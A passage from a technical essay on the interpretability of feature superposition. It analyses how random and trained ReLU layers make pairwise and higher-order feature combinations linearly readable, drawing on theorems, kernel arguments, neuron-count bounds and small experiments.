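The construction so far uses weights of 0 or 1 and a bias chosen so that neurons respond to pairs. A side effect should appear without such design, so Hänni and colleagues prove a second theorem, about an untrained layer. They draw every input weight from a normal distribution and set every bias to zero. They find that this layer also makes the AND of every pair readable to within ε, with a width on the order of 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

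The readout depends only on the signs of the neurons' input weights. For the pair a and b, a neuron's readout weight is positive if its input weights for a and b have the same sign, and negative with the same magnitude if they have opposite signs. The readout therefore compares the average outputs of these two groups of neurons.

If b is absent, a neuron's output doesn't depend on its weight for b. That weight is equally likely to have the same sign as the weight for a or the opposite sign, so the two groups have the same average output and the readout is close to zero. The same argument works when a is absent or both are.

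When both features are present, the two groups have different average outputs. In half of the same-sign neurons, both weights are positive and add up to a large output, while the other half output zero. In the opposite-sign neurons, the weights partly cancel. If the input weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other features are active, the average outputs are about 0.80 for the same-sign group and 0.33 for the opposite-sign group. The readout scales this gap of 0.47 to 1.

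The gap shrinks when other features are active, because they often push a neuron so far above or below zero that the effects of a and b on its output simply add. With eight other active features, the gap is only about 0.17. A readout scaled to return 1 in that case returns almost 3 when only a and b are active. The short statement of the theorem covers all inputs with at most s active features, but the full proof rules out this variation by also requiring all activation vectors to have nearly the same length. For inputs that don't meet this condition, Hänni and colleagues add two layers that lengthen short vectors by adding a component in an unrelated direction. Language models normalize each activation vector to a standard length, but this can't replace the added layers because it also rescales the features.

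The smaller gap also makes noise matter more. With 10,000 neurons and ten active features, the sign-based readout has a typical error of about 0.27, which is no better than the worst error of a readout that uses only a and b. When only a and b are active, the typical error is about 0.04. Hänni and colleagues chose the signs to make the proof easier, so a fitted readout may do better. Their theorem grew out of an experiment. They trained a small network on Universal AND, then replaced its first layer with random weights, froze that layer and trained only the readout. The errors were about as small as those of the original trained network. They called this weak evidence because they had not yet decided how small an error should count as success.

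Random layers also provide a mechanism for the decay postulate. ReLU bends sharply at zero, but a neuron's response to a and b, averaged over the other features that might be active, is a smooth curve that gets straighter as more features are active. A single feature's effect depends on the curve's slope, and a pair's effect depends on its curvature. The effects of larger combinations depend on higher derivatives, which shrink faster as the curve straightens. With about ten other features active, a pair affects the activations about a quarter as much as a single feature does, and a group of four about a fortieth as much. The effect of a group of three nearly vanishes when the bias is zero, because the smoothed curve's third derivative is zero at that point. Basic features are therefore more salient than their combinations in such a layer, even though nothing in the layer marks which features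 are basic.

### Who could find the readout

Both theorems establish that a readout exists, and their proofs construct it from the layer's weights. But a probe, or a later layer in training, has to learn the readout from examples. Shi and colleagues note that the construction with random subsets does not guarantee that a probe learned from finite data would work, or that training would find the construction. The relevant examples can be very rare in natural data. If each input has three active features chosen at random from 1,000, a given pair occurs in about one in 166,500 inputs.

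A researcher can avoid this problem by building a dataset in which all four cases of a and b are equally common. Such a dataset also makes the probe's task easier because features that stay constant throughout it add only a constant to each neuron's input, so they don't interfere with the probe. If only a and b varied, the activations would have four possible values, and almost any nonlinear layer with at least three neurons active on some of those inputs could move the four points out of a single plane. The theorems cover the much harder task of reading every pair on every sparse input, and a probe can succeed on a narrow dataset even when nothing close to that is possible.

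Hänni and colleagues suggest that their random-layer theorem could explain the XORs that Marks found. If so, a concept can be readable, and even account for much of the variation in the activations, without the network using it. They give the same warning about sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features, because some of those features may play no part in the model's computation. But the theorem doesn't show where Marks's XORs came from, and the XOR he tested was not readable in a copy of his model with shuffled weights.

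The theorem also means that, even on the utility view, a useful XOR could begin as a side effect. If an ordinary layer already makes many pairs roughly readable, training only has to find the readout when a combination becomes useful, rather than build the combination from nothing. It can then strengthen the combination by adjusting the weights of the layer before.

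## The case for computing only the combinations that are used

A combination that begins as a side effect still takes up room in the activations, where it can interfere with features the network uses. Before his experiments, Marks expected a network to represent an XOR only if the XOR was useful, because each one takes an extra direction and extra computation. He supported this by counting how many XORs there would be otherwise.

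Suppose that whenever two features are readable, a network makes their XOR readable too. Three features a, b and c then give a ⊕ b, a ⊕ c and b ⊕ c, and combining a ⊕ b with c gives a ⊕ b ⊕ c, for seven features in all. In general, N features become 2^N − 1, one for each non-empty group, so fifty become about 10^15. Marks thought this should greatly surprise most people, unless the XORs take no capacity of their own or networks stop after combining basic features.

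When few features are active at once, superposition can represent them in a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For 2^N features, that logarithm is proportional to N. But the 2^N possible XORs of N features don't meet this condition. An XOR is 1 when an odd number of the features in its group are present. If a feature x is present, adding x to a group that lacks it switches the group's XOR, so half of all the XORs are active on every input that has any features.

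Pairs have the same problem on a smaller scale. When 20 of 100,000 features are active, 20 × 99,980 pairwise XORs are active, almost two million, but only 190 pairwise ANDs. A network can therefore make every pairwise XOR readable with fewer active combinations by storing the ANDs and letting the readout compute each XOR as a + b − 2ab.

### Choosing combinations takes parameters

Marks counted features, but working out the resources they require takes a theory of how much each feature uses. Adler and Shavit's lower bounds are the best-known attempt at such a theory. They consider a single architecture whose weights determine which task it performs. A task is an ordered list of M ANDs, each combining two of m input features, and the architecture must be able to compute any such list.

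The proof for a network that makes no mistakes is a counting argument. If the weights take B bits to write down, they have 2^B possible settings. Each setting can compute at most one list, so 2^B must be at least the number of lists. With P = m(m − 1)/2 pairs to choose from, that number is P(P − 1)…(P − M + 1), which is at least M!. B is therefore at least log₂ M!, which is on the order of M log M.

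A network that is allowed to err on a fixed fraction of the inputs, below one half, still needs on the order of M log M bits. Adler and Shavit show this by choosing lists that differ from one another on many inputs, so one setting of the weights can't be nearly right for two of them. Shi and colleagues point out that the relevant inputs are those where an AND on the list is present. If the list contains few of the possible pairs, a network that always outputs zero is right on most other inputs.

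The minimum number of bits sets a minimum number of neurons. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, computing M ANDs therefore takes at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons per layer. A million ANDs take about 20 million bits, so a single layer with one bit per weight needs about 4,500 neurons. With four layers and eight bits per weight, about 800 neurons per layer could hold as much information.

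The number of dimensions needed to store features grows far more slowly than the bound on the number of neurons needed to compute them. If the number of active features stays the same, going from a million features to a trillion roughly doubles the dimensions, because they grow with the logarithm of the number of features. The bound on neurons rises from 4,500 to 6.3 million.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound. It computes any list of M ANDs exactly, using on the order of √M log M neurons, which is about 20,000 for a million ANDs, again ignoring constants. Each AND on the list gets its own random set of about log M neurons. Both of its inputs feed every neuron in the set, with the same weights and bias as in Universal AND. The sets overlap, but two sets rarely share many neurons, so averaging over a set keeps the leakage from other sets small. Further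 ReLU layers round the leakage away before the next step.

This method works for inputs that occur in at most M^(1/4) of the ANDs, or about 32 when M is a million. An input that occurs in more of them would disturb too many sets of neurons, so the construction gives it a single reusable set, as Universal AND does for every input. The figure of √M log M assumes that at most two inputs are active, and the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

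### A list of pairs and all pairs

The bound includes the bits needed to specify the order of the outputs, which can be most of the total. For example, 2,000 features have about two million pairs. Choosing a million of these pairs takes about 2 million bits, and ordering them takes another 18.5 million. The order matters only if something outside the layer fixes where each result must appear. If training can adapt the next layer to any arrangement, only the choice of pairs needs to be counted. Adler and Shavit prove a weaker bound for unordered lists and acknowledge that their main bound may overstate the limits on such tasks. But the choice alone can take many bits when there are more features to choose from, such as about 14 million bits for a million pairs from among 100,000 features.

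The bound seems to conflict with Universal AND. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and for M = 500 billion ANDs the bound of √(M log M) is 4.4 million neurons. Yet a layer of 600,000 neurons can make all of these pairs readable when at most three features are active.

Adler and Shavit note that the early version of Universal AND falls below their lower bound, and they stress that it doesn't put its inputs or outputs in superposition. This partly explains the result, because giving every AND a separate output also gives it its own readout, with a weight for each neuron, and these extra weights can store the choice of list. Shi and colleagues stress a more general reason, which also covers the version with inputs in superposition. Universal AND is one fixed task rather than an arbitrary list. They also rule out approximate readouts as the explanation, since a threshold at 1/2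 makes the answers exact if every error is below 1/2.

A layer that computes all pairs of features contains no information about which pairs matter. Later layers have to supply it through their own weights, and picking out one of 500 billion pairs takes about 39 bits. So a network that computes every pair still needs those bits, but only for the pairs it later uses.

This limits how well the bound supports the scarcity view. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes, and that compressing a network past some limit makes it lose abilities. They don't claim that networks avoid useless combinations. That further inference works when a network selects combinations one by one, since each useless one uses parameters that could have gone to a useful one. But a network that follows a rule for all pairs would include the XOR of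 "true" and "banana" without using extra parameters.

### Idle circuits add noise

A computation can also add noise to a network while it is not running. In the construction from *Circuits in Superposition 2*, one network with d neurons per layer runs many small circuits, each w neurons wide, and signals from the s active circuits leak into idle ones. An idle circuit's weights are still in the network, so they can pass some of this leakage on to the next layer, where it reaches the active circuits. The noise therefore depends on the total number of circuits, T, as well as the number that are active. From the second layer on, its typical size relative to the signal is about w√(sT)/d, and it accumulates over later layers.

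For a network with 10,000 neurons per layer and circuits 10 neurons wide, five of them active at a time, the formula gives noise of about 14% of the signal with 4,000 circuits and 45% with 40,000. Keeping the error below the signal on every input limits the number of circuits, T, to about d²/(s²w²), or 40,000 here, ignoring logarithmic factors. Together, those circuits would have 400,000 neurons per layer, 40 times as many as the large network, but only 4 million weights per layer, compared with its 100 million. The limit on T is a limit on parameters, and an earlier version of the framework led to the same conclusion.

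This result supports the scarcity view more directly than the counting argument does, because adding a useless circuit makes the useful ones less accurate. But the calculation assumes that the circuits' weights are unrelated. Circuits that do similar things can share components, and the circuits that compute the ANDs of all pairs of features are about as similar as circuits can be. The noise also appears only with a second layer of computation, so it doesn't affect combinations that one layer produces as a side effect and no later layer processes.

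### From 20 active features to 210

Combinations that no later layer uses still interfere with the readouts of other features. An input with 20 active features has 190 active pairs, so a layer that stores the AND of every pair has 210 active features instead of 20.

With random directions, the disturbances from s active features, each about 1/√d, partly cancel and come to about √(s/d). In 10,000 dimensions, the typical error therefore rises from 0.045 to 0.145 when the layer adds all the pairs. This is still small compared with a signal of 1, but there are also many more readouts. 100,000 input features form 5 billion pairs, and an error of 0.5 is only about 3.5 times the typical error, so about 1.4 million absent ANDs would have a readout above 0.5 on a single input. Without the pairs, an error that large would almost never happen.

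The number of dimensions needed to prevent such errors depends on what the network has to guarantee. The near-quadratic lower bound from Garg and colleagues applies when every readout has to work for every possible set of s active features, so its proof uses a worst-case set. If there are too few dimensions, every sufficiently large group of features contains two features, one of which disturbs the other's readout by more than ε/s. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that at least 2s features disturb some single readout by that much. At least s of them push the readout in the same direction, so an input with exactly s of those features active, and no others, produces an error above ε.

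Requiring only separability doesn't help much. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows in the same way even when each readout only has to be above a threshold if its feature is present and below it otherwise. If we ignore the unknown constant, their bound is about 120 times as large for 210 active features among 5 billion as for 20 among 100,000.

But an input that activates exactly the features that most disturb one readout may never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a set of active features that doesn't depend on the features' directions. If the directions are random and there is no other noise,

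d = (2s/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

dimensions are enough to keep the error of all m readouts below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here, m counts every stored feature, including the pairs. The width grows only linearly with the number of active features because their disturbances have random signs.

The same formula can also give stricter guarantees. Dividing the permitted failure probability among many sets of active features makes the readouts work for all of them at once. This table shows the resulting widths for 100,000 input features, errors below 1/2 and a success probability of 99%:

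| Sets of active features that the readouts must handle | Dimensions for 20 active features, without pairs | Dimensions for 210 active features, with all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One given set | 2,700 | 46,000 |
| Every set that 20 active inputs can produce | 33,000 | 360,000 |
| Every set of that size | 33,000 | 6.4 million |

The last row, which corresponds to the guarantee that Garg and colleagues study, overstates the width needed to add pairs. The 20 active inputs determine all 190 active pairs. There are about 4 × 10^81 ways to choose the inputs, but about 10^1639 ways to choose 210 of the 5 billion stored features, so almost none of those sets can occur. Counting only the possible sets reduces the width from 6.4 million to 360,000. The lower bound may also not apply to pairs, because the harmful set in its proof may be one that no input produces.

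The guarantee for one given set is closer to how a network behaves on a typical input. By that measure, adding all pairs still multiplies the required width by 17. A layer with 10,000 dimensions has ample room for the 20 active inputs but not for equally strong ANDs of all pairs. However, these figures are for random directions, and training might find better ones. Vompa calls the connection between the theory and language models speculative.

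A network can also reduce the interference by storing the ANDs more weakly. In the layer of 10,000 dimensions, storing each AND at a tenth of the strength of an input feature would raise the typical error for input features only from 0.045 to 0.047. But a readout for an AND would have to magnify the activations tenfold, which would give it a typical error of 0.47. A later layer could hardly use such a readout on ordinary inputs, though a researcher's probe might still succeed on a dataset where few other features vary. The limited number of dimensions is therefore a good argument against strong, reliable representations of every pair, but a much weaker argument against weak ones.

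### Computing a combination when a layer needs it

A network can avoid most of these problems by delaying the computation of a combination until the layer where it is used. As long as a and b remain readable in the residual stream, any later layer can compute their AND with one neuron, and the AND takes up no room in the layers before that. The delay also makes the computation more accurate. In 10,000 dimensions with 20 active features, interference gives the neuron's input a typical error of about 0.06, compared with about 0.2 if earlier layers had stored the ANDs of all pairs at full strength.

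Computing combinations only when they are needed takes depth. A neuron whose input includes a ⊕ b can't compute the necessary AND itself, because a neuron starts with a weighted sum. An earlier layer has to compute it, but this can be the layer immediately before. If several layers use the same AND, the network can compute it once and keep it in the residual stream. So a network that doesn't compute combinations by default still computes some in advance, but only those that proved useful in training.

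The next layer also couldn't use all the pairs. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer has only as many linear readouts as neurons, so a layer of 40,000 neurons can form only 40,000 weighted sums, however many of the 5 billion pairs are readable. Some of these sums may combine several ANDs. But if each neuron uses one AND, 40,000 neurons in the previous layer could compute them all without sharing. Sharing neurons becomes worthwhile when the network uses more combinations than it has neurons available to compute them. Adler and Shavit's construction shows that neurons can also be shared when the network computes only a selected list of combinations.

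Branwen argued for computing combinations early because the network may be unable to determine which ones it needs until it has processed the prompt. A neuron's weights are fixed after training, so a single neuron can't switch to whichever pair the prompt makes relevant. But a network could select the two features first and combine them afterward. Suppose earlier layers set a marker pᵢ to 1 if feature i is the first relevant feature and to 0 otherwise. One neuron per feature computes ReLU(xᵢ + pᵢ − 1), where xᵢ is the feature's value. Only the neuron for the marked feature can be active, so the outputs sum to that feature's value. A second group of neurons does the same for the second relevant feature, and one neuron in the next layer computes the AND of the two sums.

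For 100,000 features, this takes 200,001 neurons, compared with 5 billion for one neuron per pair. Sharing neurons could reduce both numbers. The selected features, their markers and their AND also add only a handful of active features, while storing all pairs adds 190. Trained networks may not select features this way, but given these counts, uncertainty about the task is not enough to justify computing every pair. Computing pairs early has a clearer advantage when the relevant features become clear from the prompt so late that too few layers remain to select and then combine them.

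## How the cost depends on sparsity and on the number of features combined

The number of neurons a network needs to make combinations linearly readable depends heavily on how many features are active at once. For Universal AND with a million features, going from three active features to ten raised the required number of neurons about fiftyfold. The network also needs more neurons when each combination includes more features, and fewer when a layer's input weights suit the combinations a task requires. Much of the relevant mathematics comes from work on random layers that predates the study of superposition.

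### What a random layer represents

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method makes a prediction by adding up an input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight, which is slow when there are many examples. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, sped this up by passing the inputs through a fixed random map and training only a linear readout. They designed the map so that the inner product of two outputs approximates a chosen kernel. On large classification and regression tasks, this method did better than the leading large-scale kernel machines.

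Conversely, a wide random layer with a trained linear readout approximates a kernel method, and the kernel determines how strongly the layer represents each combination of features.

Take m features, each coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, with all patterns equally common. In this coding, the product xᵢxⱼ is +1 when two features agree and −1 when they differ, so it is their XOR with the sign reversed. Each neuron computes ReLU(w·x) without a bias, and its weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. For two inputs x and x′, let t be the average of xᵢx′ᵢ over all features, which is 1 if the inputs are identical and 0 if they agree on half the features. Multiply each neuron's output on x by its output on x′ and average over the neurons. As the layer gets wider, this average approaches

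κ(t) = [√(1 − t²) + (π − arccos t)·t] / (2π).

*Quadrature-based features for kernel approximation* (2018) gives this formula for a kernel twice as large, and *Scaling Neural Tangent Kernels via Sketching and Random Features* (2021) gives the corresponding power series. Halving that series gives

κ(t) = 1/(2π) + t/4 + t²/(4π) + t⁴/(48π) + …

The term in t is a sum over single features, because t = (1/m) Σ xᵢx′ᵢ. Squaring t produces the pairs:

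t² = 1/m + (2/m²) Σ (xᵢxⱼ)(x′ᵢx′ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different features. Each single feature therefore has a weight of 0.25/m in the kernel, and each pair has a weight of about 2/(4πm²), or 0.16/m². The weight is the mean square of the coefficient that the feature or product has in a neuron's output, so it measures salience.

With 1,000 features, a single feature's weight is about 1,570 times a pair's, so the activations move about 40 times as far along the feature's direction as along the pair's. Single features account for about 73% of the activations' variance and pairs for about 23%, but that 23% is spread over 499,500 pairs.

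Three-way products have zero weight in each neuron's output. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the z/2 term contains only single features. Reversing the sign of every input leaves |z| unchanged but reverses any product of an odd number of features, so the |z|/2 term contains only products of an even number of features. No linear readout of this layer can therefore recover any part of a three-way XOR, however many neurons the layer has.

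An experiment in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) illustrates the gap. A readout of random ReLU features had to learn x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ from examples in which x₀ was always −1, so the simpler products −x₁x₂ and −x₃x₄x₅ could replace the two terms and fit equally well. The readout learned −x₁x₂ in place of the first term, but it did not learn −x₃x₄x₅ in place of the second because x₃x₄x₅ is a three-way product.

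This gap is specific to ReLU without a bias. If each neuron computes ReLU(z − 0.5), three-way products have a weight of about 0.03/m³. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) notes that extra layers also restore the missing orders. Squaring the output of ReLU restores the odd orders but removes the even orders above two, according to the coefficients in *Beyond ReLU* (2025).

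### A rate for the decay

The nearly straight response of a random layer's neurons provides a mechanism for the decay in Shah's postulate, and the kernel weights give its rate. In the layer without a bias, a four-way product has a weight of about 0.16/m⁴, which for 1,000 features is a million times smaller than a pair's. With ten features, a single feature's weight is only about 16 times a pair's. This corresponds to a factor of four in distance, which matches the earlier estimate for inputs with ten active features.

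Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, proved a more general result for wide random networks of any fixed depth. As m grows, the weight of each order-k product approaches the kernel's k-th derivative at t = 0, divided by m^k. Extra layers change the derivative but not the power of m.

When there are few features, the weights of combinations need not decay as their order rises. Yang and Salman proved that these weights never rise from one even order to the next, or from one odd order to the next, but they can stay level. In a random network with seven inputs, 32 layers, large connection weights and an S-shaped activation function, all the odd orders had equal weight. The even orders had none, so a probe could not have found any pairwise XOR. A network's tendency to represent low-order combinations more strongly therefore depends on its activation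 function and the size of its connection weights as well as on the number of features.

### Why dense inputs make pairs expensive

An infinitely wide layer makes every product with a nonzero weight readable. A finite layer can't do this for every set of products, whether its weights are random or trained. When all patterns of +1s and −1s are equally common, the products of features are uncorrelated. Linear readouts from a layer with d neurons, together with a constant, span at most d + 1 dimensions, so the fractions of the products' variance that they can explain add up to at most d + 1. With 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, readouts can explain at most 2% of the variance of an average pair. So on dense inputs, where many features vary at once, making all pairs even roughly readable takes about as many neurons as there are pairs, which is barely fewer than exact readability requires.

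A random layer doesn't concentrate its neurons on a few useful pairs, as a trained layer can. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a layer has m inputs and between m^ℓ and m^(ℓ+1) random neurons, not too close to either limit, the best readout does as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ in the inputs, and no better. With 1,000 inputs, single features become readable at around a thousand neurons, pairs at around a million, and triples at around a billion.

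The theorem assumes unlimited training data and inputs spread evenly over a sphere rather than restricted to ±1. Its positive results also assume an activation function that contains every order up to ℓ. Ghorbani and colleagues also tested a random layer on inputs with 20 to 100 dimensions. The target was the sum of the squares of half the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the others. Rotating the inputs turns this into a sum of products of pairs, and a rotation makes no difference to the random layer. The trained readout did no better than always predicting the average. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) gives a positive result on learning polynomials, which likewise needs a network whose size grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree.

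### Roger's simulation

Roger's experiment on random networks used dense inputs of this kind. He passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialized ReLU MLPs with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and trained probes for the XOR of two input coordinates. The probes failed on ordinary vectors but succeeded when each vector consisted of many copies of a shorter one.

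The kernel explains why redundancy helped. Suppose the input has 1,000 coordinates but only ten distinct features, each copied 100 times. The average of xᵢx′ᵢ over the 1,000 coordinates then equals the average over the ten features, so the kernel is the same as for a layer with ten inputs. A single feature's weight is only 16 times a pair's, and there are only 45 pairs to read. Adding more random layers or skip connections doesn't change this, because the kernel still depends only on t when all inputs have the same length.

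Copying a feature has the same effect as making it stronger. If feature i supplies a share λᵢ of the input's squared length, its weight is 0.25λᵢ, and the weight of its product with feature j is about 0.16λᵢλⱼ. The product of two features that each supply 10% of the squared length has 10,000 times the weight of the product of two that each supply 0.1%. This fits the suggestion in the discussion of Marks's experiments that networks mainly combine their fifty or so most salient features. A random layer produces that pattern without any mechanism for choosing features.

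Exact copies are an extreme case. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, studied inputs that vary strongly in d₀ directions and weakly in the rest. If the variance in each strong direction is r² times that in a weak one, the input's effective dimension is the larger of d₀ and m/r². Kernel regression then learns functions of order ℓ when the number of training examples is somewhat larger than the effective dimension raised to the power ℓ.

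Suppose an input has 1,000 dimensions, ten of them strong. Its effective dimension is 10 if the strong directions have 100 times the variance of the others, and 100 if they have ten times the variance. Learning pairs then takes on the order of a hundred or ten thousand examples, respectively, rather than a million. Roger thought features in transformers are often very redundant, but perhaps not redundant enough for XORs to appear by accident.

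### Why sparse inputs are different

Roger's failed probes seem to conflict with Hänni and colleagues' theorem that a random layer makes every pairwise AND readable. The results differ because absent features are coded differently. An absent feature coded as −1 affects each neuron as much as a present one does, so all m features contribute to every input. When absent features are coded as 0, only the s active features contribute, and s replaces m.

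With s active features, the input to each neuron is typically about √s in size. The effect of a pair comes from the bend in ReLU, and the chance that the input falls near the bend is proportional to 1/√s, so the signal is too. The rest of the neuron's output acts as noise of size √s, which averaging over d neurons reduces to √(s/d). Dividing this noise by the signal gives an error of about s/√d, so keeping the error below ε requires a width on the order of s²/ε². Hänni and colleagues' formal theorem has √(s/d) instead, but the terms in its proof give s/√d, as this estimate does.

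With ten active features, the sign-based readout has a typical error of 0.27 at 10,000 neurons, and reducing that to 0.1 takes about 73,000 neurons. With 100 active features, reaching 0.1 takes 7.3 million. The total number of features hardly matters, except that more pairs create more chances for an unusually large error.

For higher-order combinations, the signal shrinks by another factor of √s with each feature added to the combination, provided the activation function contains that order. The width therefore grows as s^ℓ/ε². Each increase in order multiplies the width by about ten when ten features are active, and by about a hundred when 100 are active.

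Layers designed for the task show a similar increase. Hänni and colleagues extend Universal AND to combinations of n features by making each neuron respond only when at least n of its input features are active. They state that this requires a width on the order of n/ε² for error ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. But in the construction they sketch, the error falls only as d^(−1/n) with width d, so the width must be on the order of 1/ε^n.

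In the earlier example with 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons gave each pair about 100 neurons to average over. Giving each triple about 100 neurons takes 100,000 neurons in total, and doing the same for each group of four takes a million. Sharing neurons still helps, since a separate neuron for each group of four would take more than 41 billion.

### The kind of error that a task tolerates

Sparsity reduces the cost only under some measures of error. The 2% limit for 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features also applies however rare the features are, if they are independent and equally common. The part of each AND that a weighted sum of its two features cannot predict is uncorrelated between pairs, so linear readouts can explain at most 2% of its variance on average.

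This is compatible with reading every AND to within a small error, because most ANDs are almost always 0. If ten of 1,000 features are active, a given pair is present in about one input in 11,000. Always answering 0 therefore has a mean squared error of about 0.0001, while a readout with a typical error of 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.01, about 100 times larger.

A later layer can still use the readout, because it can remove errors of 0.1 with a threshold and keep the occasional value near 1. But if the network's final output is a linear readout and training minimizes its squared error, representing all pairs this way gives no benefit. Sparsity therefore lets a network represent combinations with almost no extra resources only if a later nonlinear step removes the errors in the readouts.

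### Learning the input weights

A network that can choose its input weights avoids most of the cost of dense inputs. For two features coded as ±1,

ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ) + ReLU(−xᵢ − xⱼ) = |xᵢ + xⱼ|,

which is 2 when the features agree and 0 when they differ. Two neurons therefore compute the XOR exactly, whether the input has ten other features or a million. Computing M chosen pairs takes at most 2M neurons. A random layer with 1,000 dense inputs needs about a million neurons to read even one pair well, although it can then read the others too.

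Ghorbani and colleagues showed a similar contrast with a target made of cubic functions of single inputs. They aligned each neuron's weights with one input, instead of drawing them in all directions, and then fitted the readout. With 30 and 50 inputs, the error was well below that of a constant prediction. In principle, a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs is enough for this target and for the quadratic one that the random layer failed to fit. But the researchers used their knowledge of the target to choose the directions, so the result doesn't show that training would find them.

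When the target is the output of one neuron, gradient descent on a single neuron learns it from roughly m log m examples. A random layer can't learn it if the layer's width grows only as a fixed power of m. For a ReLU target, a random layer that can fit only the linear part leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no general guarantee that gradient descent would find a small network for targets that depend on several directions.

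Training the input weights is also not enough if they barely change. Very wide networks can reduce their training error with tiny changes to every weight, in which case they behave like another kernel method. Here m^ℓ neurons can fit functions of order ℓ + 1 instead of ℓ, so pairs take about m neurons rather than m². But each neuron has m trainable weights, so pairs still take about m² trained parameters. To need parameters only for the pairs in the task, the network has to turn its input weights toward the relevant features.

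An experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing, suggests that ordinary training does some of this. Ghorbani and colleagues compared a trained network of 4,096 neurons with a random layer of 321,126 neurons, so that both models had the same number of trainable parameters. The two were similarly accurate on the original images. They then added noise to the fine detail of the training and test images, which raised the effective dimension of the inputs without changing which part of the image mattered. The random layer's accuracy fell rapidly, while the trained network's fell much less. The experiment measured classification accuracy rather than particular interactions, so it is only indirect evidence about how networks compute combinations.

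### The costs side by side

The table gives approximate numbers of neurons, leaving out constant factors. It also leaves out logarithmic factors, except in the last row. "Dense" means that all m features vary independently and are equally strong.

| Inputs | Combinations to make readable | Input weights | Neurons for pairs | Neurons for order ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One or all | Random | m² | m^ℓ |
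| Dense | All | Best possible | m²/2 | m^ℓ/ℓ! |
| Dense | M chosen ones | Chosen for the task | at most 2M | at most ℓM |
| At most s active | All, to within ε | Random | s²/ε² | s^ℓ/ε² |
| At most s active | All, to within ε | Designed subsets | s²/ε² | (s/ε)^ℓ |
| At most two active | M chosen ones | Designed for the list | √M log M | no figure |

The rows for chosen weights describe what a layer can do, which training may not achieve. When ℓ is odd and greater than one, the rows for random weights assume a bias or a different activation function.

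If inputs are dense, a network can compute every combination by default only for small sets of features. Ten thousand dense features have about 50 million pairs, and no layer with far fewer neurons than that can make them all readable. A network would then do better to compute only the pairs it uses. If inputs are sparse, a random layer can make all pairs readable with a number of neurons that depends mainly on how many features are active. At a typical error of 0.1, it needs about 730s² neurons for s active features, compared with about m²/2 for a layer that gives each pair of m features its own neuron. Sharing neurons therefore reduces the total only if fewer than about one feature in 38 is active.

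Placing a real network in the table requires measuring how many of its features are active at once. In a layer with 40,000 random neurons, the sign-based readout has a typical error of about 0.14 with ten active features, which leaves most pairs usable, and about 1.4 with 100, which leaves almost none usable. Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. Researchers can count active features with a sparse autoencoder, but the count depends on a sparsity setting they choose.

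The measurement should also account for each feature's strength. A thousand weak features that make up 1% of the activations' squared length in total barely affect how a random layer combines ten strong ones. If the thousand make up 99%, the layer's pairwise combinations of the ten become about 10,000 times weaker.

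## Whether training finds circuits that share neurons among combinations

The neuron counts so far are for weights that someone designed or drew at random. In practice, networks are trained by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss. Gradient descent may not find a circuit that shares neurons among many combinations, even if one exists. Researchers have looked for such circuits in trained networks small enough to reverse-engineer, and their findings depend heavily on how the loss is defined.

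### Training on every pair

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network on Universal AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of inputs. Hänni and colleagues had designed weights for this task by hand. Newgas's network had m = 100 inputs, of which s = 3 were active in each example, and d = 1,000 ReLU neurons. A trained linear readout had to give the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. With 1,000 neurons, the network could not use a separate one for each pair.

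Both inputs of a given pair are active in only about 1 in 1,650 of these examples, and neither is active in 94% of them. A network could therefore get a low squared error by always outputting 0. To prevent this, Newgas weighted the errors so that the cases with neither, one and both inputs active counted equally. Training also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

The network learned the task. Its input weights took almost exactly two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern. Every neuron reads every input and contributes to the readout of every pair, whereas in the hand-designed circuit most weights are 0 and each neuron reads few inputs.

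For any two inputs a and b, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights for a and b. With a bias of 0.05 and no other input active, the classes have these outputs:

| Class | Weight for a | Weight for b | Share of neurons | Neither active | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9/16 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 3/16 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
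| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 3/16 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1/16 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let each letter stand for the average output of its class. The AND of a and b is then

4(A + C − B1 − B2).

When both inputs are active, this is 4 × 0.25 = 1. When only a is active, A and B1 are both 0.15 and cancel, while B2 and C are both 0. The other two cases also give 0.

This cancellation doesn't depend on the particular numbers. It works like the sign-based readout that Hänni and colleagues built for a random layer, with A and C as the same-sign neurons and B1 and B2 as the opposite-sign ones.

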